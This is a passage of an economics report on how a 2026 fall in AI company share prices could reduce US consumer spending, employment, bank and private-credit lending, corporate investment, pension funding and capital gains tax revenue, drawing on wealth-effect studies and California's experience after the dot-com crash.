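Another difficulty is that people change their shareholdings for reasons connected with their spending. Someone who gets a large pay rise may buy both shares and a boat, and will then have larger gains in a good year. Di Maggio and colleagues therefore used the gains each household would have made if it had kept its earlier portfolio. This reduced the estimated response from 53 cents per dollar to 23 for the poorer half of households, ranked by financial wealth, but made little difference for the richest 5 percent.

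Households in the top 30 percent by financial wealth spent about 3 cents of each dollar gained, with little variation within that group. The poorer half spent 23 cents but owned less than 7 percent of all shares, so if everyone else spent 3 cents, the average across all share wealth would be about 4.4 cents. Spending from gains depended on how large households' savings were relative to their income. Those with savings worth less than six months' income spent almost 40 cents of each dollar gained, as the cushion theory would predict.

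All these households spent 40 to 60 cents of each extra dollar of dividends, but most spent far less of each extra dollar of share price gains. Baker, Nagel and Wurgler (2007) had found in American data that people spend dividends more readily than price gains. This is hard to explain with the standard theory, because paying a dividend lowers a company's value by the same amount. But many people seem to treat dividends as income and price gains as savings. Large technology companies tend to pay small dividends relative to their share prices, so a fall in AI shares would mostly reduce price gains, which people spend less of.

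### A lottery among Danish investors

*Dynamic Spending Responses to Wealth Shocks* (Andersen, Johannesen and Sheridan, 2021) uses monthly data on about 390,000 households from Denmark's largest retail bank, covering 2009 to 2016. The bank's records directly show card purchases, bills and cash withdrawals, as well as which shares each customer held every day.

The researchers compared households that started a month with portfolios of similar size, risk and past returns, but with different shares in them. One household's shares then happened to do better than the other's. The researchers left out anyone who owned shares in their own employer. They also found that spending by the households with the better-performing shares had not already been growing faster before the gains, which is strong evidence that expected income does not explain the result.

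A one-dollar gain in share wealth raised spending by 3.8 cents over the following year. The increase was almost 15 cents among the third of households with the least cash and investments relative to their income, and 3 cents among the third with the most. People who checked their accounts about once a month reacted nearly as much as those who logged in every few days, so checking less often does not seem to weaken the effect much.

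The 3.8-cent estimate may be a little low, because some customers also spent money through other banks. The estimate for customers who used only this bank was 5.4 cents, though with a wider margin of error.

These designs are limited to measuring the wealth effect. They compare households within the same country and period, which removes anything that affects all households at once, including the general loss of confidence in a crash. If falling share prices also frighten people who own no shares, total spending will drop by more than the Danish figure implies. The investors in the Danish sample were also fairly old, with the oldest member of the average household over 60.

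### Savings locked in retirement accounts

The Swedish and Danish studies both leave out retirement accounts, where many Americans hold all their shares. In *Consumption-Wealth Comovement of the Wrong Sign*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2004) studied records of about 40,000 401(k) accounts at five large companies from 1998 to 2000. They compared coworkers whose funds had unexpectedly good or bad returns to see who then changed the percentage of pay they saved.

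Savers who were lucky with their investment returns went on to save more, whereas the standard theory predicts that they would save a bit less and spend more. Choi and colleagues conclude that people repeat whatever has recently paid off, so a saver who sees the account grow feels encouraged to put more in. In an older survey that they cite, 11.6 percent of shareholders said the rising market of the 1990s had led them to save more, while only 3.4 percent said it had led them to save less.

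If this habit also holds when shares fall, 401(k) savers would save slightly less after a crash and spend slightly more. The slight drop in Vanguard savers' average contribution in 2022 is consistent with this. But the study doesn't measure spending. It assumes that people adjust their saving through the 401(k), so it would miss someone who raised their contribution by drawing down a bank account. It also covers only people still at work, over a few years that were mostly very good for shares.

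Retirees probably respond differently from workers, because those who live off their accounts have fewer ways to avoid cutting their spending after a crash than people who live off their pay. Reddick (2026), in *Does the Form of Retirement Wealth Matter for Spending?*, found that Americans aged 65 and over with larger account balances spend more, as do those with larger guaranteed retirement incomes. The study compares richer and poorer retirees, so it doesn't show what one retiree would do after a crash.

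The main estimates measure different kinds of wealth:

| Source | Kind of wealth | Change in yearly spending per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Beach and colleagues | All household wealth, US, after 2012 | 2.7 cents |
| Beach and colleagues | Shares, including retirement plans, US | About 1 cent |
| Di Maggio and colleagues | Shares outside retirement accounts, richest 30 percent, Sweden | About 3 cents |
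| Andersen and colleagues | Shares outside retirement accounts, Denmark | 3.8 cents |
| Choi and colleagues | 401(k) accounts, US | Below zero |
| Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek | Shares, US counties | 3.2 cents |
| Oxford Economics | Shares, US | 5 cents |

Treating retirement accounts separately removes much of the disagreement between estimates. Di Maggio and colleagues wrote that Americans held more than $32 trillion of shares, about $15 trillion of it outside retirement accounts. If people spend 4 cents per dollar of the shares outside these accounts and nothing from those inside, they spend an average of 1.9 cents per dollar of all shares. If they spend 2 cents per dollar of the shares inside, the average is 2.9 cents.

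The most reasonable guess is that American households cut their yearly spending by an average of 2 to 3 cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose. A $10 trillion loss would then reduce spending by $200 billion to $300 billion a year. The average would reach 5 cents, the figure from the economic forecasting firm Oxford Economics, only if retirement savers cut spending by about 6 cents, more than other investors do. That seems unlikely from the wealth effect alone, though a general loss of confidence could push the total that high. The average would be as low as 1 cent only if retirement savers spent more after a loss, as Choi and colleagues' results imply they might.

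### Losses, gains and the speed of the response

Most of these estimates come largely from periods when share prices rose, and they treat a loss as cutting spending by as much as an equal gain would raise it. Losses may have a larger effect, because a family that gains $10,000 can leave it in the account, while one whose savings have fallen too low may feel that it has to cut back.

Berben, Bernoth and Mastrogiacomo, in *Households' response to wealth changes*, studied how Dutch households responded to gains and losses on shares during the boom of the 1990s and the crash that followed. Households responded almost three times as strongly to losses as to gains, according to the Dutch economic policy institute CPB (2006). For each euro they lost on shares, they saved over 20 cents more and spent that much less.

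The ratio is more useful than the 20-cent estimate, which is several times what the Danish and Swedish studies found for most share wealth. The losses come from a single crash, in which the value of the Dutch stock market fell by more than 100 percent of GDP, and people had other reasons to worry in those years. If spending responds three times as strongly to losses as to gains, an average response of 3 cents per dollar could mean 1.5 cents for gains and 4.5 cents for losses. A $10 trillion loss would then cut spending by $450 billion instead of $300 billion.

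Other evidence suggests that big losses might have less effect on spending per dollar than small ones. Andersen and colleagues found that spending responded more per dollar when a household's return was close to zero than when it was far from zero, though they did not separate gains from losses. Spending also depends on expectations. After the 2008 crash, Americans who thought the stock market would recover within a year cut their spending much less than those who did not.

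The cumulative effect of share wealth on spending builds slowly. In Denmark, a dollar gained in share wealth raised spending by a total of 0.2 cents in the first month, 1.6 cents over six months, 7.5 cents over two years and 11.9 cents over three. People changed their spending at once, but by a small amount that they sustained each month. A fall in share prices that reverses within a few weeks should therefore reduce spending very little, while one that lasts for years would keep spending lower throughout.

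### Spending since October 2026

American consumer spending slowed in October. It rose 0.3 percent in dollars and not at all after inflation, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026). Retail sales growth fell from 0.8 percent in September to 0.2 percent, which ABC News' *Shoppers slowed spending in October with high prices leading to caution* (2026) attributed to high prices and economic uncertainty. Disposable income rose 0.5 percent after inflation, so people could have spent more, but they saved 4.1 percent of their income, about half a percentage point more than in September.

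Falling share prices are unlikely to have caused the pause in consumer spending in October. The S&P 500 set its record early that month and was still close to it five weeks later. *U.S. Consumers Press Pause After Strong Spending Last Quarter* (Bramwell, 2026) describes October as a breather after a surge in spending earlier in the year, which fits the dates better. The index was about 5 percent below its record by 17 November, when *A falling stock market could put a dent in consumer spending* (Marketplace, 2026) raised the possibility of a wealth effect.

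Consumer sentiment rose while shares fell. The University of Michigan's index rose 3.5 points to 51.5 in November, according to onvista's *USA* (2026). Joanne Hsu, who directs the survey, said cheaper petrol had improved the finances of people with little wealth and, to a lesser extent, those with moderate wealth. The preliminary December figure was higher again, at 55.7, though still low by past standards. Econbrowser's *Preliminary UMich Sentiment Upside Surprise* (2026) attributes part of the December rise to politics, because expectations improved among Democrats and independents after the midterm elections and worsened among Republicans.

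*Consumers Are Now Worried About an AI Bubble, Michigan Survey Says* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that in early November sentiment improved for almost everyone except the households with the most shares. Hsu also noted growing concern about an AI bubble in people's comments. The wealth effect would predict a split between shareholders and others. But the survey covers only about 500 households, so the figures for any one group are rough, and sentiment is often a poor guide to spending.

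Even a perfect measure of spending might not show a drop yet, because households may still be responding to earlier gains in wealth. At the close on 4 December, the S&P 500 was 6.7 percent below its record, a loss of about $5 trillion for American households. If annual spending changes by 2.5 cents for each dollar of wealth gained or lost, that loss would lower it by $125 billion. But the $10.71 trillion that households gained in the second quarter would raise it by almost $270 billion, and much of that increase would not have happened yet. The Bureau of Economic Analysis will publish its November spending figures, the first to cover the steepest part of the fall in share prices, on 23 December.

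## How a fall in AI shares reaches employers and jobs

When a fall in AI shares leads shareholders to eat out less, restaurants need fewer waiters. The fall can also reduce employment in ways that depend little on consumer spending. Companies may build less because raising money has become expensive, lenders with losses on data centres may turn away other borrowers, and employers may have to put money into their pension plans that they would otherwise have invested in their businesses.

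### Share wealth and local jobs

As with spending, share prices and employment may fall together because a recession is coming. *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) deals with this problem by comparing US counties. When the market falls, a county whose residents own many shares loses much more wealth than one in the same state whose residents own few, although both belong to the same national economy.

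Nobody records share wealth by county, so the researchers estimated it from the dividends that residents reported on their tax returns between 1989 and 2015. They added an estimate for retirement accounts, multiplied the total by the return on the whole US market each quarter, and divided the result by what the county's workers earned in a year. If residents own shares worth twice the county's annual pay, a 10 percent fall in the market loses them the equivalent of 20 percent of that pay.

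Take two counties in the same state, one with share wealth of three times annual pay and one with share wealth equal to annual pay. If the market falls by 20 percent and stays down, the first loses 60 percent of a year's pay and the second 20 percent. The estimates, which come from about 2,900 counties, imply these differences between them seven quarters later:

| Employers | Jobs in the richer county | Total pay in the richer county |
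|---|---|---|
| All | 0.3 percent lower | 0.9 percent lower |
| Shops, restaurants and hotels | 0.8 percent lower | 1.3 percent lower |
| Farms, mines and factories | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Total pay falls more than employment because employers also cut hours or hold down wages. Home builders, who are not in the table, also react strongly.

Shops and restaurants depend on customers who live nearby. A furniture factory sells across the country, so its sales hardly change when people nearby feel poorer. The lack of any clear response at factories also makes other explanations less likely. For instance, if rich counties did badly after a market fall because local companies found it harder to raise money, their factories should have cut jobs too. Jobs in the richer counties were also not growing at a different rate from jobs elsewhere before share prices moved.

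To get from pay to household spending, the researchers used a short formula:

effect on local pay = spending response × labour share × local multiplier

Each extra dollar of share wealth raised pay by 3.23 cents a year, an estimate scaled up from pay in shops and restaurants. Dividing this figure by the labour share times the local multiplier gives the spending response. The labour share, the part of income that goes to workers, is about two-thirds. The local multiplier is about 1.5, because waiters who earn less also spend less in the same county. Two-thirds times 1.5 is 1, so the spending response is also about 3.2 cents per dollar of wealth. With a labour share of 0.6 and a multiplier of 1.33, it would be about 4 cents.

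The estimate of 3.2 cents is uncertain, because the same calculation gives only about 2 cents without the 130 counties that contain the headquarters of an S&P 500 company. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues caution against giving this lower figure too much weight, since those counties have more than half of all share wealth and pay. Still, the results fit 2 to 3 cents, the range that the studies of household spending support best, about as well as they fit 3.2 cents.

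### From counties to the whole country

Households that lose money may also put off buying a car. The people who would have built it probably live in another county, so a comparison between counties misses their lost pay, but the national total includes it. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues therefore assume that a loss of share wealth cuts pay across the whole economy by at least the same percentage as it cuts pay in local shops and restaurants. This is reasonable because, nationally, pay in shops and restaurants has moved almost one for one with pay in other industries. The knock-on effects should be at least as large nationally, since a smaller share of spending leaves the country than leaves a county.

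The national effect is then

fall in total pay = 3.23 percent × (share wealth ÷ annual pay) × fall in share prices

with the last term written as a fraction. In 2015 Americans owned shares worth 2.67 times annual pay, so a 20 percent fall would have reduced total pay by at least 1.7 percent after two years and hours worked by at least 0.7 percent. Hours usually change about one and a half times as much as the number of jobs. That makes the loss roughly 0.5 percent of jobs, or a little over 700,000 in an economy with 160 million employees.

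The calculation treats savings in retirement accounts like other shares. If people ignored those accounts, pay would fall by 1.3 percent. The calculation also assumes that losses work like gains in reverse. The county data fit this assumption, but share prices fell in only about 25 percent of the quarters, so the estimate for losses is rough. The Dutch evidence also suggests that household saving responds much more strongly to losses than to gains.

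The calculation's most important assumption is that the Federal Reserve does nothing. The Fed would normally cut interest rates if a crash threatened jobs, which would offset part of the damage. It has less freedom to do so when inflation is high, as it was in late 2026. Economists still expected a rate rise after a weak jobs report on 4 December, according to Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026).

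Share wealth has also grown much faster than pay since 2015. In mid-2026, households held $74 trillion of shares, five to six times annual wages and salaries. If the relationship still holds, the same percentage fall in prices would now eliminate about twice as many jobs.

Job losses would take time to appear. In the county data, employment starts to respond one or two quarters after share prices change and settles at its new level after one to two years. A crash that reverses within weeks should therefore have little effect on employment, as on spending.

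### Which companies invest less when their shares fall

A company can pay for a new factory from its profits, by borrowing or by selling new shares. Suppose a company with 100 million shares wants to raise $1 billion by selling new ones. At $100 a share it sells 10 million, and the buyers get 9 percent of the company. At $60 it has to sell 16.7 million, and the buyers get 14 percent. The existing owners give up more of the company to build the same factory, which economists call a higher cost of capital.

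Baker, Stein and Wurgler (2003), in *When Does the Market Matter?*, worked out when a low share price should stop a project. If a company must sell shares to go ahead, each dollar it invests has to create value of at least

1 + u × (1 − d)

where u is how far the share price is below what the company is really worth, as a fraction, and d is the part of the project that the company can pay for with debt. If the shares are 40 percent too cheap and debt covers half the cost, the project must be worth $1.20 for every dollar spent. A company with plenty of cash can go ahead with anything worth more than $1.

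They tested this on 52,101 yearly observations of US companies from 1980 to 1999. They counted a company as dependent on selling shares if it had low cash flow, low dividends, little cash and a lot of debt. They then compared each company's investment with the ratio of its market value to the accounting value of its assets. When that ratio fell by 1 (from 2.5 to 1.5, say), the most dependent fifth of companies cut investment by 3.3 percent of their assets and the least dependent fifth by 1.2 percent. The larger cut is more than half of what the median company invested in a year, which was 6 percent of its assets.

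A share price may also fall because the company has fewer good projects, in which case it would invest less even with unlimited cash. Baker and colleagues addressed this by looking at share prices over the following three years. Shares that later did badly had probably been overpriced, and those that did well had probably been underpriced. Investment was more closely tied to these apparent pricing mistakes at dependent companies than at others. Later returns are a very noisy measure of such mistakes, but the result is hard to explain by the quality of companies' projects alone.

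By this standard, the four companies that spend most on AI are not very exposed. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have large profits and can borrow cheaply. AI laboratories and specialist data-centre companies depend much more on investors. Anthropic raised its $81 billion before the worst of the November fall, but OpenAI is still unlisted, and potential investors can compare its price with Anthropic's. If laboratories cannot raise money, they rent less computing power, and the big four then have less reason to build. A fall in share prices could therefore reduce the big four's investment too, even though they do not need to sell shares to fund it.

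Many technology companies also pay staff partly in shares. If the share price halves, a $100,000 award falls to $50,000, and the employer has to replace the lost pay or risk losing people. Either choice leaves less money for hiring.

### How much growth and work depend on AI spending

The big four spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. Their plans for the whole year grew until July and then barely changed:

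| Company | Planned for 2026, as of January | As of late October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft cut its spending plan by $5 billion in October because other companies were late in delivering capacity, not because it wanted less capacity. After that month's results, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) described demand for AI as "hot". But all these plans date from before the November fall, so they can't show how the companies reacted to it.

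This spending adds to economic growth only while it is rising. The big four spent about $96 billion more in the third quarter than a year earlier. At an annual rate, that is $384 billion, or 1.2 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. If three-quarters of that increase went to US sites, it would have added about 0.9 percentage points to growth before adjusting for inflation.

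That figure does not subtract imports. GDP counts only what a country makes, and many of the servers and chips in American data centres come from Taiwan, South Korea and Mexico. If two-thirds of the American spending goes on imported equipment, the contribution drops to about 0.3 points. Economists' estimates for 2025 had a similar gap, at about one point before subtracting imports and between zero and half a point after. Claims that AI investment is holding up the whole US economy usually rely on the figure that includes imports.

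Fitzgerald's numbers also suggest that this boost was already fading. The companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September. If they keep to their plans, they will spend another $205 billion to $225 billion in the last quarter, about the same as in the third. Spending could therefore stay at a record level and still add almost nothing to quarter-to-quarter growth.

Jobs depend more on the level of spending than on its growth, because electricians have work as long as somebody is building. There are no official statistics on how many jobs depend on AI spending. If three-quarters of $730 billion in AI spending goes to American sites, and a third of that pays for work done in the country, that is about $180 billion. The average American worker produces about $200,000 a year, so this would support very roughly 900,000 jobs, or 0.6 percent of the total. They include builders, electricians,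 makers of cables and cooling systems, and workers at power companies and chip plants. The true number could easily be 50 percent lower or higher.

Under the same assumptions, a 30 percent cut in spending would threaten about 270,000 American jobs at first, and more once those workers cut their own spending. Much of the damage would fall on factories abroad, but American builders would still suffer quickly because they depend on new projects. Finished data centres would keep their staff, but a data centre can need more than a thousand workers during construction and fewer than 200 once it is running.

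### From data-centre debt to other borrowers

A lower share price also makes borrowing more expensive. Shareholders bear losses before lenders do, so lenders treat the value of a company's shares as a cushion. Suppose a data-centre company owes $50 billion and its shares are worth $200 billion. Debt is then 20 percent of the combined value of its debt and shares. If the shares fall by 60 percent, that figure rises to 38 percent, and lenders will want a higher interest rate on new loans. At a yield of 8.3 percent, SpaceX's $32 billion of debt costs about $2.7 billion a year in interest. Each extra percentage point would cost another $320 million a year, which the company couldn't spend on equipment or staff.

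The large cloud companies borrow mainly by selling bonds to insurers, pension funds and bond funds. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold about $120 billion of bonds in 2025, roughly four times their annual average over the previous five years. The strongest companies could probably repay their debts with income from their other businesses even if their AI investments did poorly. Oracle is less able to do this because it borrowed heavily to build data centres for a few large customers.

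Data-centre developers usually start with bank loans and may later replace them with bonds repaid from rent. In October 2025, for example, Meta and funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl formed a joint venture to build a data centre in Louisiana for about $27 billion. The venture raised most of the money from bond investors, chiefly the fund manager Pimco. Meta's first lease lasts only four years, though it has promised to cover part of any loss in the building's value if it leaves. The investors therefore rely on Meta's credit as well as on demand for data centres.

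Financial trouble at an AI laboratory can affect lenders that never lent to it. In 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over roughly five years. That averages $60 billion a year, which is more than OpenAI's revenue in late 2026. To supply the computing power, Oracle rents sites from developers, who borrow against that rent. If OpenAI paid less than it had promised, the loss could pass from Oracle to a developer and then to the developer's lender, such as a bank in Tokyo or an insurer in Iowa.

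A bank with such a loss may have to lend less to everyone. Suppose it must hold at least $10 of its shareholders' money for every $100 of loans, and it has only that minimum. If it loses $1 billion on data centres, it has to raise $1 billion from investors or shrink its lending by $10 billion. Raising money is hard in a crash, so the bank may refuse to renew credit even for a healthy bakery chain. In practice banks hold more than the minimum, so they can absorb moderate losses without cutting lending this sharply.

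Insurers and private credit funds, which lend directly to companies, are less exposed to sudden withdrawals than banks. But many medium-sized employers now borrow from these funds, and banks lend to the funds. A fund with large losses on data centres would probably make fewer new loans, even if nobody demanded money back. This would hurt small employers most, because they can't sell bonds to the public instead.

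This is the hardest of the four routes to measure. Many of the loans are private, so outsiders can't add up what each lender would lose. The value of the collateral is also uncertain. A lender that seizes an office building can usually find another tenant, but AI chips lose value within a few years, and many lenders might try to sell them at the same time. Lenders would face these losses if borrowers or their customers stopped paying, not simply because share prices fell.

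### When employers have to top up pensions

Some older American companies still run defined-benefit pension plans and may have to contribute more when the shares those plans hold lose value. In the doctoral thesis *Pensions, corporate finance, and public policy*, Rauh (2004) examined what companies give up to make these extra contributions.

Simply comparing companies that have underfunded pensions with others can mislead, because a struggling carmaker, for example, may have both a weak pension plan and few projects worth investing in. Rauh used the fact that the payments required under US funding rules did not rise smoothly with the shortfall. Two companies with similar plans could owe very different amounts because one was just past the point where the rules became stricter. Rauh could therefore account for the state of the plan itself and measure how investment changed with the required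 payment.

In data from 1990 to 1998, companies cut capital spending by about 60 to 70 cents for each dollar they had to pay into their pension plans. The cuts were largest at companies that found it hard to borrow. Some evidence suggested that competitors without such plans made up part of the lost investment, so the national loss would be smaller than these companies' total cuts.

Other economists later found that a small number of badly underfunded companies accounted for much of this result. Among companies close to the points where the rules changed, required payments reduced hiring and research but not capital spending. These findings cast doubt on the exact figure of 60 to 70 cents, though for workers a cut in hiring is about as bad as a cut in capital spending. Campbell, Dhaliwal and Schwartz (2012), in *Financing Constraints and the Cost of Capital*, found that required contributions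 also raised companies' cost of capital, but again only at those that had trouble raising money.

*Pension funding constraints and corporate expenditures* (2013) found that large listed British companies with higher pension contributions paid much lower dividends. Stricter funding rules under the Pensions Act 2004 strengthened the effect on both dividends and investment. When a company cuts its dividend instead of its investment to fund pensions, shareholders bear the cost and workers may not notice.

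The pension route is probably much weaker in the United States now than in Rauh's data. Most large company plans have moved heavily into bonds, and the rules allow 15 years to make up a shortfall. Suppose a plan has $1 billion, exactly enough to cover its promises, with a quarter in shares. A 35 percent fall in shares would leave it $87.5 million short. Making that up over 15 years at 5 percent interest would cost the company $8.4 million a year, and on Rauh's estimate it would invest about $5 million to $6 million less. With 60 percent in shares and seven years to make up the shortfall, the company would pay $36 million a year.

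Interest rates could make the pension shortfall larger or smaller. If investors move into government bonds as shares fall, interest rates drop, which raises the present value of the promised pensions just as the plan's shares lose value. If rising interest rates cause the crash, the present value of the pensions falls, which offsets some of the loss on the shares.

### Silicon Valley after 2000

The dot-com crash shows how severe the effects can be where many technology companies are close together. Employment in the San Jose metropolitan area, in Silicon Valley, fell by about a sixth between 2000 and 2004. The country lost only about 2 percent of its jobs. Unemployment in Santa Clara County rose from around 2 percent to more than 8 percent, and employment in the San Jose area did not return to its 2000 level until about 2015.

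Shareholders' loss of wealth explains only a small part of the job losses. If residents of the area owned shares worth four times annual pay and lost half of that wealth, the county estimates imply that employment would fall by 1.5 percent. If they lost three-quarters, it would fall by 2.3 percent. Jobs also disappeared because telecoms and internet companies stopped buying equipment, and because start-ups that depended on investors' money closed when they could not raise more. Falling share prices contributed to the start-up closures, but prices fell partly because companies had stopped buying equipment.

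An AI crash would probably hit employment hardest in a few places. The companies that have gained the most market value employ fairly few people. Nvidia, worth about $4 trillion in late November, has roughly 40,000 employees, so even deep cuts there would hardly show in national figures, though they would matter a great deal in Santa Clara, where it has its headquarters. Towns with large data-centre building sites could also lose many jobs, and unlike Silicon Valley they may have few other employers to hire electricians and pipefitters.

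### Jobs that AI replaces

Employers may also cut jobs because AI can do the work, but this is a separate process and may even happen while share prices are rising. If a bank replaces half its call-centre staff with software and keeps its customers, its profits go up. A fall in AI shares would first threaten the jobs of waiters, home builders and data-centre electricians, while replacement by AI threatens workers such as customer-service staff and junior programmers.

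The two can also work against each other. If investors sell AI shares because the technology is less useful than they had hoped, employers will replace fewer workers with it. An office worker might then keep a job they would otherwise have lost to AI, while a builder loses theirs.

It is often hard to tell whether a particular layoff was caused by a fall in share prices or by AI replacing workers. A software company whose shares have halved may tell investors that AI has made its staff more productive, because that sounds better than admitting it is short of money. Some companies may also cut staff to pay for chips, in which case neither is the cause. Employers' explanations are therefore weak evidence. Better evidence is which jobs disappeared and whether the employer still produces as much without them.

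### The November 2026 jobs report

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of about 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The report came out on 4 December, two weeks after the low point in share prices, but the timing alone does not show that the two are connected.

The dates make this very unlikely. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people on the payroll in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. On 11 November the S&P 500 was still less than 3 percent below its record. Nearly all of the steep fall came after most employers had settled the payrolls that the survey counted.

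Hiring was also weak in September, before share prices peaked. The bureau has since cut its estimate of jobs added that month from 60,000 to 3,000, and its October estimate from 165,000 to 144,000, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026).

The losses by industry do not clearly point to the market either. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs and retail 6,000, and these are the industries where the county study would lead one to look. But manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs, which Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, credits partly to huge investment in AI. Construction gained 8,000. If companies had already begun to cancel data centres, construction is one of the first places where it should have shown. (One month's figures for a single industry are too rough to prove much in either direction.)

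Other explanations for the weak hiring fit better. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) connects it with high interest rates and inflation. There were also fewer people to hire. The labour force shrank by 178,000 in November and by a million over the year, which is why unemployment could fall to 4 percent in a month when employers cut jobs. Carl Weinberg, chief economist at High Frequency Economics, called the report "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wanted a job had one. His view is hard to reconcile with wages, which rose 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent, since employers who are desperate for staff usually pay more.

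Dean Baker of the Center for Economic and Policy Research took a calmer view in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). Employers added an average of 47,000 jobs a month from September to November. Baker said that is enough to keep unemployment from rising when there is almost no net immigration, though it is well below the 2026 average of 71,000 a month.

Any effect of the autumn fall on jobs should begin to appear in 2027, if share prices stay down. American households were about $5 trillion poorer on 4 December than at the market's peak. If that loss lasted and the Federal Reserve did not respond, the estimates by Chodorow-Reich and colleagues would imply about 500,000 fewer jobs after two years, or about 20,000 a month. For part of that time, the much larger gains in share wealth in the spring would be raising employment. The monthly jobs figure has a margin of error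 of more than 100,000, so an effect of this size could not be seen in any single report.

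## How share prices move tax revenue

A fall in share prices can cut a government's income even if nobody loses a job. Shareholders declare smaller profits, and employees who receive part of their pay in shares owe less income tax. The loss can also affect people who own no shares, because taxes pay for their schools and health care.

### Which taxes respond

Capital gains tax responds most directly to share prices. An investor who buys shares for $10,000 and sells them for $15,000 has a realised gain of $5,000. If the investor held the shares for more than a year, the US federal government takes up to 23.8 percent of the gain. California taxes it like wages, at up to 13.3 percent. Neither government taxes the gain until the investor sells the shares.

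Share prices affect income tax revenue by changing people's pay. An engineer who is due 1,000 of the employer's shares has $200,000 of taxable pay if the price is $200 on the day they arrive, but only $120,000 if it is $120. Employers usually withhold the tax straight away, so revenue can drop within weeks of a fall in prices. The federal government recovers some of the loss through company tax, because the employer deducts the value of the shares from its taxable profit, and that deduction is now smaller. But companies pay 21 percent and the best-paid employees pay 37 percent, so the government still loses revenue. Bankers' bonuses also shrink when fewer companies list their shares or buy one another.

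Other taxes matter less in the United States. Banks and insurers pay less profit tax if they earn less from markets. The federal estate tax applies only to fortunes above $15 million a person, and heirs never pay tax on gains that built up before the owner's death. Sales taxes fall if shareholders spend less. The loss up to 4 December might eventually lead American households to cut spending by $125 billion a year. If a third of that cut was on goods taxed at 7 percent, states and cities would lose about $3 billion a year.

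A loss inside a 401(k) has almost no immediate effect on tax revenue. The government taxes the money only when the saver withdraws it, so a fund manager can sell Nvidia shares at a large profit or loss without changing anyone's tax bill that year. If a balance falls from $100,000 to $88,000 and stays down, the government eventually collects less tax because withdrawals are smaller, possibly decades later.

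Most of the swing in revenue therefore comes from technology workers' pay and from taxable accounts, where the richest tenth of households own most of the shares. The swing can still affect a teacher who saves through an index fund and pays none of this tax, because the teacher's school may depend on the revenue.

### Why revenue falls by more than prices

The yearly revenue from capital gains tax is roughly

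revenue = t × p × G

where t is the tax rate, G is the total gain that investors have built up, and p is the proportion of it that they realise that year by selling. A fall in prices reduces G by a larger percentage than the price itself:

percentage fall in gains = percentage fall in price × (value of the shares ÷ gain)

Suppose investors own shares worth $1,000 billion that cost them $600 billion, so their gain is $400 billion. If they realise a tenth of that gain and the tax rate is 20 percent, the government collects $8 billion. If prices then fall by 20 percent, the shares are worth $800 billion and the gain halves to $200 billion.

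Investors who don't need the money may also wait for better prices, so p falls to 8 percent. Some will sell other shares they bought near the peak and deduct the loss from their gains.

| Step | Taxable gains | Tax at 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | $40 billion | $8 billion |
| Prices fall by 20 percent | $20 billion | $4 billion |
| Investors realise 8 percent of gains instead of 10 | $16 billion | $3.2 billion |
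| They deduct $6 billion of losses on other shares | $10 billion | $2 billion |

A 20 percent fall in prices has cut revenue by 75 percent. The size of the drop in revenue depends heavily on when people bought their shares. If a share falls from $100 to $80, someone who paid $5 for it still has a gain of $75, while someone who paid $90 has a loss of $10.

Losses can hold revenue down after prices recover. American investors whose losses exceed their gains can deduct up to $3,000 a year from other income and carry the rest forward indefinitely. An investor with a net loss of $100,000 in 2027 and gains of $40,000 in each later year would use the old loss to offset all the gains of 2028 and 2029, and would next pay tax on gains in 2030, on $29,000.

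Tax revenue can also stay high for a while after share prices peak, because long-standing owners still have large gains to realise and pay much of the tax the following April. On 4 December 2026 the S&P 500 was about 6 percent higher than at the start of the year, so tax payments in April 2027 could be strong even if share prices keep falling over the winter.

### California after 2000

California shows the effect most clearly, because it has many technology workers and a steep income tax. Its income tax revenue rose by 44 percent in two years during the dot-com boom and then fell by 26 percent in one. (The state's fiscal year runs from July to June, and the General Fund is its main account.)

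| Fiscal year | Income tax revenue | General Fund spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–99 | $30.9 billion | $57.8 billion |
| 1999–2000 | $39.6 billion | $66.5 billion |
| 2000–01 | $44.6 billion | $78.1 billion |
| 2001–02 | $33.0 billion | $76.8 billion |
| 2002–03 | $32.7 billion | $77.5 billion |
| 2003–04 | $36.4 billion | $78.3 billion |

California's income tax from capital gains and share options dropped from about $17 billion in 2000–01 to about $6 billion a year later, which accounts for nearly all of the fall in its income tax revenue. Californians' realised capital gains fell from about $119 billion in 2000 to $49 billion in 2001 and $33 billion in 2002, a drop of 72 percent over two years. The average level of the S&P 500 fell 30 percent over the same period. Income tax revenue did not pass its 2000–01 level until 2005–06.

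The state had treated the boom as if it would last. Spending rose by 35 percent in two years, and the Legislature cut the annual fee on vehicles. When revenue collapsed, the state at first relied on borrowing and delayed payments. By the spring of 2003, Governor Gray Davis put the budget gap at $38 billion, about half of annual General Fund spending.

Davis's government tripled the vehicle fee, returning it to its old level, and the public universities raised student fees by about 30 percent. Voters removed Davis that October, partly out of anger over the vehicle fee, and his successor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, cancelled the increase on his first day in office. In March 2004 voters approved up to $15 billion of bonds to cover past deficits. California finished repaying this debt from the dot-com crash in 2015, well into the next boom.

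### Federal income tax from 2001 to 2003

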